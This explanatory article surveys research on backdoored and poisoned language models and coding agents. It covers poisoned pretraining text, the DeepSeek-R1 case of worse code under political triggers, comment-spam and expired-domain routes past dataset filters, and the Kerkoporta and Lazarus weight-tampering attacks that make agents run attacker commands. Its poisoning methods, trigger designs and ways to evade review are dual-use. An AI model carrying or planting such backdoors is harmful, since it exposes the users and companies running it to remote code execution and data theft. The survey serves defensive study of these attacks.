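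Mada argues that a reviewer who only checks whether the bug is gone would approve the altered code. He didn't test this on reviewers. An experienced one might well ask why a security repair prints an unrelated message. A real vulnerability would be harder to notice than the message, but the model would have to fit it to different code each time without breaking anything. Mada says an attacker could train a model to do this, but his experiment doesn't show how reliably it would work. He works for AISLE, which sells security tools for companies that run open-weight models.

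### From a flaw to a break-in

Suppose an online shop uses a poisoned model to build the page where customers leave reviews. The model leaves a cross-site scripting flaw in the page, and the attacker posts a review that contains a script. When an administrator opens the review, the script runs in the administrator's browser, which acts as the confused deputy. The script can do whatever the administrator can do on the site. It might create a new administrator account (privilege escalation) or send out the customer list (data exfiltration). The model is no longer involved by this point, so switching it off would not help.

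A lot has to go right for the attacker before that happens:

1. **The shop has to use the poisoned model.** An attacker who altered a published model needs people to download that copy. One who poisoned training data needs the developer's filters to miss it.
2. **The trigger has to turn up in real work.** A year will arrive by itself. A particular codebase matters only if someone who works on it chooses this model.
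3. **The flaw has to leave the program working.** If the page crashes, a developer will probably rewrite the code and remove the flaw by accident.
4. **The code has to pass testing.** Most tests check that a program does what its users want, and a vulnerable review page still displays reviews. A security scanner is more of an obstacle, because it looks for common mistakes such as cross-site scripting.
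5. **A reviewer has to approve it.** This is easier if the same change also repairs a real bug, as in Mada's experiment, or if the reviewer is another copy of the poisoned model.
6. **The shop has to deploy the code where the attacker can reach it.** A flaw in an internal tool may be useless to someone outside the company.
7. **The attacker has to find the flaw before someone fixes it.** The model doesn't report where it has left one. An attacker can read the changes to an open-source project, but has to probe a private website from outside.

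These obstacles greatly reduce the chance that any one piece of code leads to a break-in. In an invented example, a model writes the flaw in 90% of triggered tasks, 30% of the flaws pass testing and review, half of those reach a public page, and the attacker finds 20% of the ones that do. The chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 2.7% per triggered task. Over 100 independent triggered tasks, the chance of at least one success would be about 94%.

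Real tasks wouldn't be independent. A reviewer who sees the same strange mistake three times may start to suspect the model, and an attacker who knows what the mistake looks like can search many websites for it. Still, review and scanning are worthwhile even if nobody can find the backdoor. In this calculation, cutting the share of flaws that get through from 30% to 3% would reduce the chance of a success over those 100 tasks to about 24%.

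### Developers and outsiders

Hubinger and colleagues had full control over the training of their sleeper agents. An outside attacker has far less control, so the study might seem to apply mainly to dishonest developers. flyingpenguin's blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* notes that the adversary in the study is the trainer, which is also a reason to worry about companies that keep their weights private. The post adds that a malicious fine-tune doesn't affect customers who stay with a verified official release.

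The objection is right that *Sleeper Agents* mainly shows whether a backdoor survives once it is in a model, and doesn't show how easily an outsider could put one there. Later experiments fill much of that gap. Paxton-Fear and Mada altered models that other organisations had released, and Hu and colleagues gave their simulated attacker access only to web text.

How much a backdoor's persistence matters depends on when the attacker acts. If the attacker poisons web text, the backdoor must survive all of the developer's later training, so the findings of *Sleeper Agents* matter a great deal. If the attacker alters a finished model and republishes it, the backdoor has to survive further training only if the victim fine-tunes the model.

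That attacker still needs people to download the model, and people do download altered models from strangers. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. An attacker could use the same route, although nothing suggests that these models contain backdoors. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open-source model.

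### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive topics

The closest thing to a suspected case involves a model's original developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. That November, the US security company CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

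CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test that combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer. The descriptions had no bearing on the code required. CrowdStrike ran each combination five times, for 30,250 answers in total, and a second language model rated how vulnerable the code was. With no customer description, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or about 8 percentage points. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

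CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, so a filter in DeepSeek's app can't have caused the difference. The model also refused 45% of the requests for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its written reasoning. In a separate test, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked for a website for a Uyghur community. Every version had severe flaws, while websites for a football fan club had much milder ones. One of the Uyghur sites worked but left the administrator's page open to everyone.

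Chance could account for some of the headline figure. With 250 answers per customer description, the margin of error is at least 5 percentage points. Across 121 descriptions, about six would cross the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance, and CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it corrected for this. The rating model's ratings matched a human's on 91% of 85 sampled answers. Random rating errors shouldn't favour one customer over another, but CrowdStrike doesn't say whether that model was given the political wording. Still, chance is a poor explanation for several related subjects having the same effect.

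Deliberate sabotage is possible, since a saboteur working for the Chinese state might choose to target the affected groups. But the backdoor would be weak, with an attack success rate of 27% and a false trigger rate of 19%, compared with 100% and 0% for Mada's models. A weak effect might be easier to deny, but it would also leave the attacker with little idea of which programs contained a useful flaw.

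CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has unintended effects on unrelated behaviour. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". If DeepSeek trained the model to respond negatively to certain subjects, the model may have learned to do worse work when they came up. The high refusal rate for Falun Gong fits this explanation. CrowdStrike also found the bias, often stronger, in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, which suggests that such associations can pass from one model to another.

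Unusual details may also make the model's code worse regardless of their political content. CrowdStrike's list of places and groups included Taiwan, Hong Kong and the Islamic State, but no obscure and uncontroversial place such as Bhutan. If code for a customer in Bhutan were equally bad, politics would explain little of the effect. It would also help to know whether the model gives Tibetan customers worse answers on tasks other than code. Emergent misalignment would probably affect those answers too, whereas a saboteur interested in break-ins would have no reason to make them worse.

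CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. Without evidence of intent, the finding doesn't count as model poisoning. Semgrep points out that one user may see poisoning where another sees alignment. An organisation that works on Tibet would face much the same risk whether or not the behaviour was intended. It would have to test the model with its own prompts, because a general coding benchmark wouldn't mention Tibet.

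## Poisoned web text that leads an agent to run an attacker's command

A vulnerability in generated code helps an attacker only after someone has approved and deployed the code. An attacker can exploit an agent with command-line access more directly, because its harness runs the commands the model writes. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues described the first backdoor that does this and comes entirely from poisoned pretraining text. When the trigger appears, the agent writes a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it, which gives the attacker remote code execution. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so they don't have to decide in advance what to do with the machine.

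The attacker in this experiment can only add text to the pretraining data, which is less control than the researchers had in *Sleeper Agents* or than someone has when republishing an altered checkpoint. The attacker doesn't know the model's design or the format of the conversations it will later learn from, and everything the developer does after pretraining is clean.

### Building a poisoned agent from scratch

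Hu and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, built models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. They copied the design of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, and trained each model themselves on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web text already filtered for quality. In the main runs, 0.1% of the tokens were poison, which is 100 million tokens, or about half a million documents of 200 tokens each.

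Three stages of clean training followed: fine-tuning, preference training, and trial and error on command-line tasks.

The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. The first was a rare string, which the attacker has to plant somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The second was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths are common on that company's computers, and an employee may well type one into a request, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything more once the poisoned text is in the training data.

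For each trigger, Hu and colleagues wrote about 1,000 test prompts and ran the agent 32 times on each. A program then checked whether the output contained the attacker's command. Nobody ran the commands, but a second language model reviewed a sample and judged that 98.5% of those triggered by a file path and 93.7% of those triggered by the rare string would have worked. A harness that runs commands without user approval would therefore have run nearly all of them successfully.

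Models trained without poison never wrote the command, even when the trigger was present. After their later training, the poisoned models never wrote it on a standard set of 300 command-line tasks. When the researchers removed the rare trigger string from the test prompts, the poisoned models wrote the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. At most 1% of prompts produced it at least once in 32 attempts.

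The poison did no visible harm to the models' ordinary work either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After all later training, they produced exactly the right command in 11.5% of command-line tasks, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. A developer comparing these scores would have had no reason to suspect poisoning. The low command-line scores also show that these agents were limited.

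### How often the agent wrote the command

The table gives the attack success rates of Hu and colleagues' models after the last stage of training, with 0.1% poison. Each figure is an average over three models that differ only in the random choices made during training.

| Model size | File path: any of 32 attempts | File path: single attempt | Planted string: any of 32 attempts | Planted string: single attempt |
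|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Larger models did worse on every measure, but individual models varied a lot around the averages. With the file path, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models scored from 24% to 84% over 32 attempts. The three largest models were more consistent, at 88% to 97%.

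The later training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. For the largest models and the file-path trigger, the 32-attempt rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end. Immediately after pretraining, it had averaged only 30.2%, and in one model it was 1.3%. Hu and colleagues think the rate was lower then because a freshly pretrained model doesn't yet know the conversation format used in the test, and that the backdoor becomes visible once fine-tuning teaches the model that format. A developer who tested for backdoors before fine-tuning might therefore miss one, even if they knew the trigger.

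These results come from poison written as ordinary prose. Poison that imitated agent conversations reached only 3.2% with the file path and zero with the planted string. The more effective poison is also harder to filter out, because ordinary prose is harder to recognise as poison than fake conversations are.

The file path seems about nine times as effective as the planted string, but some of that difference may come from the tasks in the prompts. The file-path prompts asked for help setting something up, and one example mentions a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script is a fairly natural response. The planted string came with unrelated tasks such as inspecting files or logs, and the researchers had removed any request to download or install software.

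Hu and colleagues also don't report how often a poisoned model writes the command when a setup request contains another company's path. If it often does, the backdoor would be less selective than it looks, and people outside the target company would notice strange downloads. Souly and colleagues ran this kind of test on their refusal backdoor and found that it was seldom triggered by phrases similar to the real trigger.

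### One attempt or thirty-two

Researchers call the 32-attempt measure Pass@32 and the single-attempt rate Pass@1. Which one matters depends on how many chances the attacker gets.

Suppose an attacker targets one company and uses its file paths as the trigger. The company's engineers mention these paths in requests every day, and the attacker needs to succeed only once, so 92.7% is a reasonable estimate of the odds. If only one administrator makes such a request, and only once, the odds are roughly even, which is still a serious risk to the company.

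The choice of measure matters much more for the planted string. An attacker who puts the string on a popular web page expects many agents to read it, usually once each. At 1.8% per attempt, 1,000 visits would produce about 18 commands, which could be worthwhile for an attacker who doesn't care whose machines they get into. But an attacker targeting one person whose agent visits the page once would have only a 1.8% chance of success, and quoting 10.5% would overstate that chance almost sixfold.

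Repeated attempts also help the attacker less than the single-attempt success rate suggests. With the planted string, one of the largest models wrote the command in 3.96% of single attempts. If every prompt had carried the same chance, at least one of 32 attempts would have succeeded on about 73% of prompts (1 − 0.9604³²), but the actual figure was 20%. The successes must have clustered on certain prompts. An attacker who can vary the surrounding text would therefore probably gain more by doing so than by waiting for the same request to recur.

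### Smaller amounts of poison

Half a million documents is a lot to insert into a training set, so Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts. Because pretraining is expensive, they trained only one model for each amount. The table shows results for the largest model with the planted string.

| Share of the data | Tokens of poison | Documents | Any of 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
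| 0.1% | 100 million | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

According to the paper's abstract, the attack still works at 0.0005%. At that level, the command appeared on 14 of 1,000 prompts with the trigger and never on the same prompts without it, but only about one in 1,400 individual attempts succeeded. The attack also did slightly better with 500,000 tokens of poison than with 10 million, which the researchers attribute to chance, so it would be unwise to read a trend into the bottom two rows.

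Much less evidence exists about small amounts of poison for the file path, the more dangerous trigger. The largest model learned the backdoor from half a million poisoned documents but not from 250, and nobody has published a result for that model between those two amounts. The two smaller models were trained on 2,500 poisoned documents and never wrote the command after their final stage of training.

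Hu and colleagues trained five models on 250 poisoned documents, and the attack success rate was zero for all five. This is surprising because, in the best-known result on pretraining poisoning, 250 documents were enough for the attack to work.

### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published what was then the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents carried a harmless payload, meant to make the model produce gibberish when a trigger appeared.

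They measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when each token of a text is hard to predict from the ones before it. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

Larger models normally train on more text, and the 13-billion-weight model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The same 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data and 0.00016% of the largest's, yet they worked about equally well. Souly and colleagues also trained some of the smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text, which made little difference. In another experiment, they trained an existing model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used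 in training, even when their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%.

Token counts are a better basis than document counts for comparing this study with Hu and colleagues' work, because the two teams' documents differed greatly in length. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues' 250 documents contained only about 50,000, so their run with 2,500 documents, at 500,000 tokens, is the closer match. Anthropic similarly notes that an attacker who could guarantee that one web page would enter the training data could simply make the page longer.

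About the same amount of poison produced reliable gibberish in one experiment and a 1.4% success rate in the other. Hu and colleagues measured their backdoor after three further stages of training, whereas Souly and colleagues stopped after pretraining and did not test whether theirs would last. The extra training probably isn't the main reason for the difference, because it barely weakened Hu and colleagues' backdoor. In their 2024 pretraining experiments, Zhang and colleagues also found that a gibberish backdoor survived fine-tuning and preference training when only 0.001% of the data was poison.

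The payload is a more likely explanation, because an agent has to reproduce a particular command and address exactly, in a conversation unlike anything in the poisoned documents, while almost any nonsense counts as gibberish. Hu and colleagues' failures with 250 documents support Anthropic's warning that more complex behaviours might not follow the same pattern, although Hu and colleagues also used shorter documents.

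### Share or number

How much text an attacker must poison depends heavily on whether a backdoor requires a fixed share of the training data or a fixed amount. For a hypothetical model trained on 10 trillion tokens, an attacker who needs 0.1% of the data must supply 10 billion tokens, or 50 million documents of the length Hu and colleagues used. If a fixed 100 million tokens is enough, the attacker needs only 0.001% of the data, and the poisoned text becomes easier to hide as the training set grows.

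Hu and colleagues' main results can't settle this, because all their models read the same 100 billion tokens and neither the share nor the amount of poison changed. They also trained a few smaller models on less text, which allows a rough comparison at 50,000 documents with the planted string. The 32-attempt rates were 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These rates should have been similar if only the number of documents mattered, or risen steadily with model size if larger models were always easier to poison.

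There was only one model of each size, so luck probably plays a large part. The middle-sized models in the main experiment were trained on ten times as many poisoned documents but averaged only 4.0%.

Clean data may not dilute the poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples, which failed to teach a backdoor. Adding clean examples with the same task and format made the backdoor reliable. The clean examples help the model learn that the strange behaviour depends on the trigger, which the poisoned examples alone leave unclear. The effect may be much weaker in pretraining, because most of a web crawl is unrelated to the poison, whereas clean fine-tuning examples can closely resemble the poisoned ones.

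### Getting the text past the filters

Hu and colleagues added their poison to FineWeb after its makers had filtered it, so they assumed that attacker-controlled text had already made it into a developer's training data. Getting it there may be the hardest part of the attack, and Anthropic thinks it is the main limit attackers face.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that some outsiders could get poisoned text into training datasets. Many datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired domain that is still on the list. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia shortly before a dataset's makers copy it. Building on that work, Zhang and colleagues estimated that such edits could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, and thereby 0.27% of one pretraining dataset. The latter figure is nearly three times the poisoned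 share in Hu and colleagues' main experiment.

However, this estimate relies on Wikipedia supplying 4.3% of the data. In Dolma 3, a newer open dataset, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of documents, so the same edits would affect about 0.004% of them. Vandalism across 6.5% of Wikipedia would also attract much attention, and the developer could switch to an older copy.

Comment sections offer a wider target. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set. They did this by simulation, to avoid spamming real websites, and multiplied three probabilities:

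0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

In a sample of pages from a public web archive, 3.4% had a comment section. The text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of those then survived filtering for language and quality. An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 documents into the data, but would only need to post comments on the 6,500 or so that have a comment section.

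The same arithmetic gives about 65,000 comments for 2,500 documents and 13 million for half a million. Graf and colleagues' comments were also much shorter than Hu and colleagues' documents, and their estimate doesn't account for spam filters and moderators, which would presumably remove many comments. The smallest amount in Hu and colleagues' experiments looks achievable for a determined spammer, but the amount that made the backdoor dangerous looks very difficult to reach this way.

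Some people are already trying to poison web crawls. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use to feed crawlers false or meaningless text. It found 564 distinct documents from three such sources in the first half of 2026 in Common Crawl, the archive from which FineWeb is made. It also found one page in FineWeb itself, after a search of two of the crawls that went into it. None of this text was meant to plant a backdoor, but the FineWeb page shows that unwanted text can reach a released training set, although the search found little of it there.

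One of these tools writes plausible documentation full of deliberate errors. One public filtering process let through 0.1% of its text, FineWeb's let through 13%, and another let through 50.8%. The filters that removed the text did so because of its format, and none checked whether it was true. Hu and colleagues' poison is also readable technical prose, so an ordinary quality filter would probably let some of it through, though they didn't test this.

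Every poisoned document has to associate the trigger with the same attacker's address, which gives the developer one advantage. An unknown address that appears in half a million unrelated documents should be fairly easy to find if anyone searches for it, but at 2,500 documents it could pass for the address of an obscure piece of software.

### What this means for frontier models

Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because the attack succeeded more often on larger models, with no sign of levelling off. The worry is reasonable, but it extrapolates from three small models to ones orders of magnitude larger. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with a different payload, a bias towards one brand. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Those models had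 at most 1.3 billion weights, so they are no better a guide to frontier models. A brand preference may also be easier to train away than a command that never comes up in later training.

Commercial developers also take steps that neither experiment included. Many give the model a final round of training on carefully chosen text between pretraining and fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues say nobody knows how this would affect the poison. A more capable agent might recognise an unexplained download as suspicious, but it might equally be better at remembering the attacker's rule.

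The 250-document study covers larger models, with up to 13 billion weights, and is much better evidence that extra clean data doesn't protect a model. But it tested whether poisoning could make models output gibberish, and those models had no safety training. It doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a frontier agent run an attacker's command, and the zeros reported by Hu and colleagues are a reason to doubt that they could.

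A developer who can't rule out poisoning can still stop the payload. Hu and colleagues recommend sandboxes, tight permissions, lists of approved commands and human approval for risky ones, although they didn't test any of these. An agent without internet access could still write the attacker's command, but the download would fail. The attack also relies on a fixed address, which a company can block for every agent at once after someone identifies it. The researchers did not show that poisoned web text could plant a more flexible payload, such as one that adapts its commands to the machine it runs on.

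## Tampered model files for coding agents: Kerkoporta and Lazarus

An attacker who alters a finished model has an easier job than one who poisons web text, because the victim often runs the file as it is, while the poisoner can't control what the developer does with the text. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers helped publish two demonstrations of such tampering on agents that use a command line. In both, a trigger makes the model write a tool call that the attacker chose, and the harness carries it out.

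*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which someone fine-tunes an open-weight coding model and publishes it as an improvement. The team, from Northeastern University and Microsoft, named the attack after a gate that, according to one historian, let Ottoman troops into Constantinople in 1453. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Lazarus, an attack by someone who can overwrite a model's stored weights. It needs to change fewer than ten of the model's neurons. Blake Bullwinkel and Giorgio Severi of Microsoft's AI Red Team worked on both papers.

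### Who could carry out each attack

The Kerkoporta attacker chooses the training data, the training procedure, the trigger and the payload. After publishing the checkpoint, the attacker has no further control over it, including who downloads it or which harness that person uses. A small company could afford the hardware. Syros and colleagues planted the backdoor with one data-centre graphics processor, then used four for a second stage of training.

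The attacker also has to get the trigger in front of the agent. In these experiments, the trigger was a rare keyword in a tool's output, such as the contents of a file. A real attacker could plant the keyword in a public code repository and wait for an agent to read it, but the attack would work only if that agent was running the attacker's model. Few agents would both run the model and read the keyword unless the model became popular or the attacker knew who was using it.

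According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), the Lazarus backdoor could be planted by an insider, someone with a stolen account, someone with access to a build pipeline, or anyone who publishes a modified copy of a model. Even a company that trains all its own models is therefore exposed.

A neuron in a language model is a small unit of calculation with its own weights. It responds to certain patterns in the text so far and makes certain next tokens more likely. Many neurons have almost no effect on ordinary text, and Lazarus repurposes a few of these. They stay almost inactive until the trigger appears, and then each one forces a single token of the payload into the output. A seven-token payload takes about seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of the smallest model tested. Each neuron has thousands of weights, but the edit still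 changes only a tiny fraction of the weights in a model with 8 billion.

Researchers have edited weights to plant unwanted behaviour before. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration in which Mithril Security made a model repeat one falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. Lazarus instead makes the model take an action, which is much more dangerous if the model runs an agent.

The paper's abstract says Lazarus works "without model training", which is true of the basic version, where the new weights are calculated directly. The main success rates come from a second version, which also briefly tunes the edited neurons. The basic version also worked in most settings, but it usually disturbed the model's ordinary output much more.

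In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, discovered the core idea, which is that someone could edit such neurons one at a time and chain them to write a whole command. Zeng and colleagues call the discovery autonomous. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* adds that the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos had asked Claude to investigate whether a model could be backdoored without retraining. Claude found much of the answer, which the team then spent months testing and formalising. This affects who could attempt such an attack, since an attacker could ask an AI model the same question without knowing how to answer it.

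Microsoft has not seen any attacker use Lazarus, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

### How often the payload worked

Syros and colleagues tested two of Alibaba's open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which have 4 and 9 billion weights and can run on ordinary hardware. They chose three payloads, each attacking a different goal of computer security. The first attacks confidentiality by making the user's terminal send every later command to the attacker. The second attacks integrity by giving the attacker remote control of the machine. The third attacks availability by deleting the files the agent is working on.

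The researchers inserted the trigger into five popular open-source repositories not used in training, then gave the agent an ordinary task in each. The table shows the attack success rates for two amounts of poisoned training data.

| Payload | 4B model, 600 poisoned examples | 4B model, 1,200 | 9B model, 600 | 9B model, 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports later commands | 32.7% | 94.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
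| Lets the attacker connect | 44.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 89.0% |
| Deletes the files | 63.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% | 94.0% |

A trial counted as a success only if the payload ran and had its intended effect. Hu and colleagues, in their work on poisoned web text, had only checked whether the agent wrote the attacker's command. Larger models were more vulnerable in that study, but here the 9-billion-weight model did better in some rows and worse in others. This comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about models much larger than either.

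In eleven of the twelve combinations of model, payload and amount of poison, the payload never appeared without the trigger. The exception was the larger model trained on 1,200 examples of the payload that lets the attacker connect. It produced the payload in a quarter of the clean trials in one repository and in none in the other four, for an average of 5%. A company whose code resembled that repository would probably find the backdoor quickly, while one with different code might never see it.

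The paper's abstract gives a maximum success rate of 96.2%. The smaller model reached this with the confidentiality payload after the second stage of training. (The paper's comparison of harnesses lists 97.0% for a model of the same size.)

Lazarus succeeded more often on one model and much less often on another. Zeng and colleagues edited NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT to respond to triggers either in the user's request or later in the session. Editing Nemotron with 23 example sessions was enough to make it produce the payload in at least 98.8% of triggered test sessions. The table compares Nemotron with Qwen when the trigger appeared later in the session.

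| Model | Neurons edited | Success with 23 examples | Success with about 2,400 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 51.0% | 83.7% |

The abstract nevertheless describes Qwen and Gemma as "equally vulnerable". The phrase is fair if it means only that the researchers backdoored every model they tried, but it describes the success rates poorly. An attacker with 23 examples succeeds almost twice as often against Nemotron as against Qwen. The Hacker News reports that the rates for Qwen and Gemma ranged from 51% to 99.5%, depending on the set-up.

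Even the lower success rate of 51% would give an attacker an 88% chance of succeeding at least once if an agent met the trigger in three independent sessions (1 − 0.49³). Real sessions may be too similar for this figure to be exact, but a company shouldn't treat the lower rate as a partial defence.

These rates measure less than Kerkoporta's do. Zeng and colleagues replayed recorded sessions and checked whether the model predicted every token of the payload, a harmless command that prints a marker. Nothing ran, so the test doesn't show how often a complete attack would succeed. The Hacker News reports that when Nemotron wrote freely instead, it produced the command in about 99% of triggered sessions. It also describes a separate demonstration in which an edited Nemotron worked normally on a faulty web server for three turns. When the server then returned a connection error, the model wrote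 a command that downloaded and ran a script. That edit used ten neurons, just above the "fewer than ten" in the abstract.

None of the clean recorded sessions set off the payload. Nemotron was tested on about 2,100 of them for each type of trigger, so its actual rate of false triggers could still be as high as about 0.14%. When the model wrote freely, the payload appeared in 0.14% of clean sessions in one set-up.

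### Poisoned datasets

Kerkoporta's success depends heavily on the number of poisoned training examples. Syros and colleagues mixed theirs with about 2,400 clean ones, each a recording of an agent solving a coding task. In a test of the confidentiality payload, the attack never succeeded in unfamiliar repositories with 240 or fewer poisoned examples, although the models sometimes learned the backdoor for tasks like those in the training data.

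Chat models are much easier to corrupt. Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model stop refusing requests when a trigger was present. A Kerkoporta model has to write a precise tool call in the middle of a long task, which is probably harder to learn. The results don't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters more for agents, because the two rose together.

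Poisoned data is also a concern for companies that fine-tune their own agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post from Microsoft's security researchers, treats poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints together as supply-chain attacks that can lead to remote code execution. Three of its authors also worked on *Kerkoporta*. Defenders benefit from considering both attacks together because vetting every downloaded model does not protect against a poisoned dataset.

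The Kerkoporta figures give some idea of which dataset attacks are plausible. An outsider who adds a few dozen examples to someone else's dataset would probably achieve nothing with this kind of payload. Someone who publishes a whole dataset can decide how much of it to poison, and 1,200 examples were a quarter of Syros and colleagues' training data. A company that fine-tuned a model on such a dataset would plant the backdoor itself. However, poisoning that much of a dataset is hard to hide. A reviewer who opened ten examples at random would have about a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of seeing a poisoned one, but would still have to recognise it.

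### Moving between harnesses

A malicious tool call works only if the harness accepts it. Each harness has its own tool descriptions and call format, and the attacker doesn't know which harness a victim will use. Syros and colleagues took their training sessions from Claude Code, then tested the same poisoned models in Pi, an open-source harness, and in OpenAI's Codex.

| Harness | 4B model | 9B model |
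|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| Pi | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Codex | 37.3% | 63.0% |

Pi's command-line tool resembles Claude Code's, while Codex requires the model to express the same command differently. This probably explains Codex's lower rates. Changing the harness mainly affected whether the backdoor activated, and when a model produced the payload, it was almost always correct.

An attacker can also restrict the backdoor to one harness. In another experiment, the models were meant to produce the payload only if the keyword appeared and the harness offered a particular tool found in Claude Code. The attack success rate was 62.8% for the smaller model and 95.0% for the larger one. When the researchers removed the tool or switched to Pi, the rate fell to zero for both, even with the keyword present. A company that tested such a model in a different harness from the one its staff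 used would miss the backdoor, even if it knew the keyword. The larger model produced the payload on clean input more often than the smaller one, at rates of 1% to 5%, so repeated testing might still reveal the backdoor.

Zeng and colleagues tried to make a single Lazarus edit work in several harnesses, using Qwen3.6-27B and a payload that deletes a decoy folder. In the two harnesses whose real sessions they used to fit the edit, the edited model produced the correct call in 74.8% and 26.2% of triggered sessions. In another harness, whose format they had not used in the fitting, the rate was 40%. The unfamiliar format did better than one of the familiar ones, so familiarity can't be the main factor in success. An attacker therefore needn't know the victim's harness in advance, though knowing it would help.

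### What the owner would notice

Planting the Kerkoporta backdoor made both models worse at ordinary work, as measured by TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects. The smaller model's average score on the command-line tasks fell from 31.0% to 24.1%. The larger model also became slower, running out of time on 92 of the SWE-bench problems, compared with 46 for the original.

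An attacker who wants people to download the model has to repair this damage. To do this, the second stage of training rewarded the model for completing ordinary coding tasks. The smaller model then scored 35.6% on the command-line tasks, better than the original, and 40.9% on SWE-bench, slightly below the original's 42.9%. The larger model did not recover as well, scoring 36.5% on the command-line tasks and 47.3% on SWE-bench, compared with 40.9% and 54.3% for the original.

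According to the abstract, the poisoned models "can outperform the clean baseline", which would give people a reason to install them. When every task is counted, only the smaller model did so, and on only one of the two benchmarks. The larger model also beat the original on the command-line tasks when timeouts are excluded. An attacker could still advertise the best result and omit the others. An honest developer could presumably get a similar improvement by giving the original model the same second stage of training, so a good score is not a sign of poisoning.

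The repair barely changed the attack success rate, which went from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger one. Syros and colleagues conclude that training a model to behave well on ordinary tasks isn't an effective defence. Their evidence comes from a short course of training that the attacker designed. A customer might fine-tune the model for much longer and on different data, and fine-tuning of that kind nearly eliminated the backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied.

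Lazarus needs no repair stage because it leaves most of the model unchanged. The unedited Qwen3.6-27B completed 41 of 88 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a set of agent tasks, and each of two edited versions completed 37. With one attempt per task, a difference of four could easily be due to chance. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, the edited versions scored between zero and about four percentage points below the original on single attempts. A buyer would have no reason to reject the edited model based on these scores alone.

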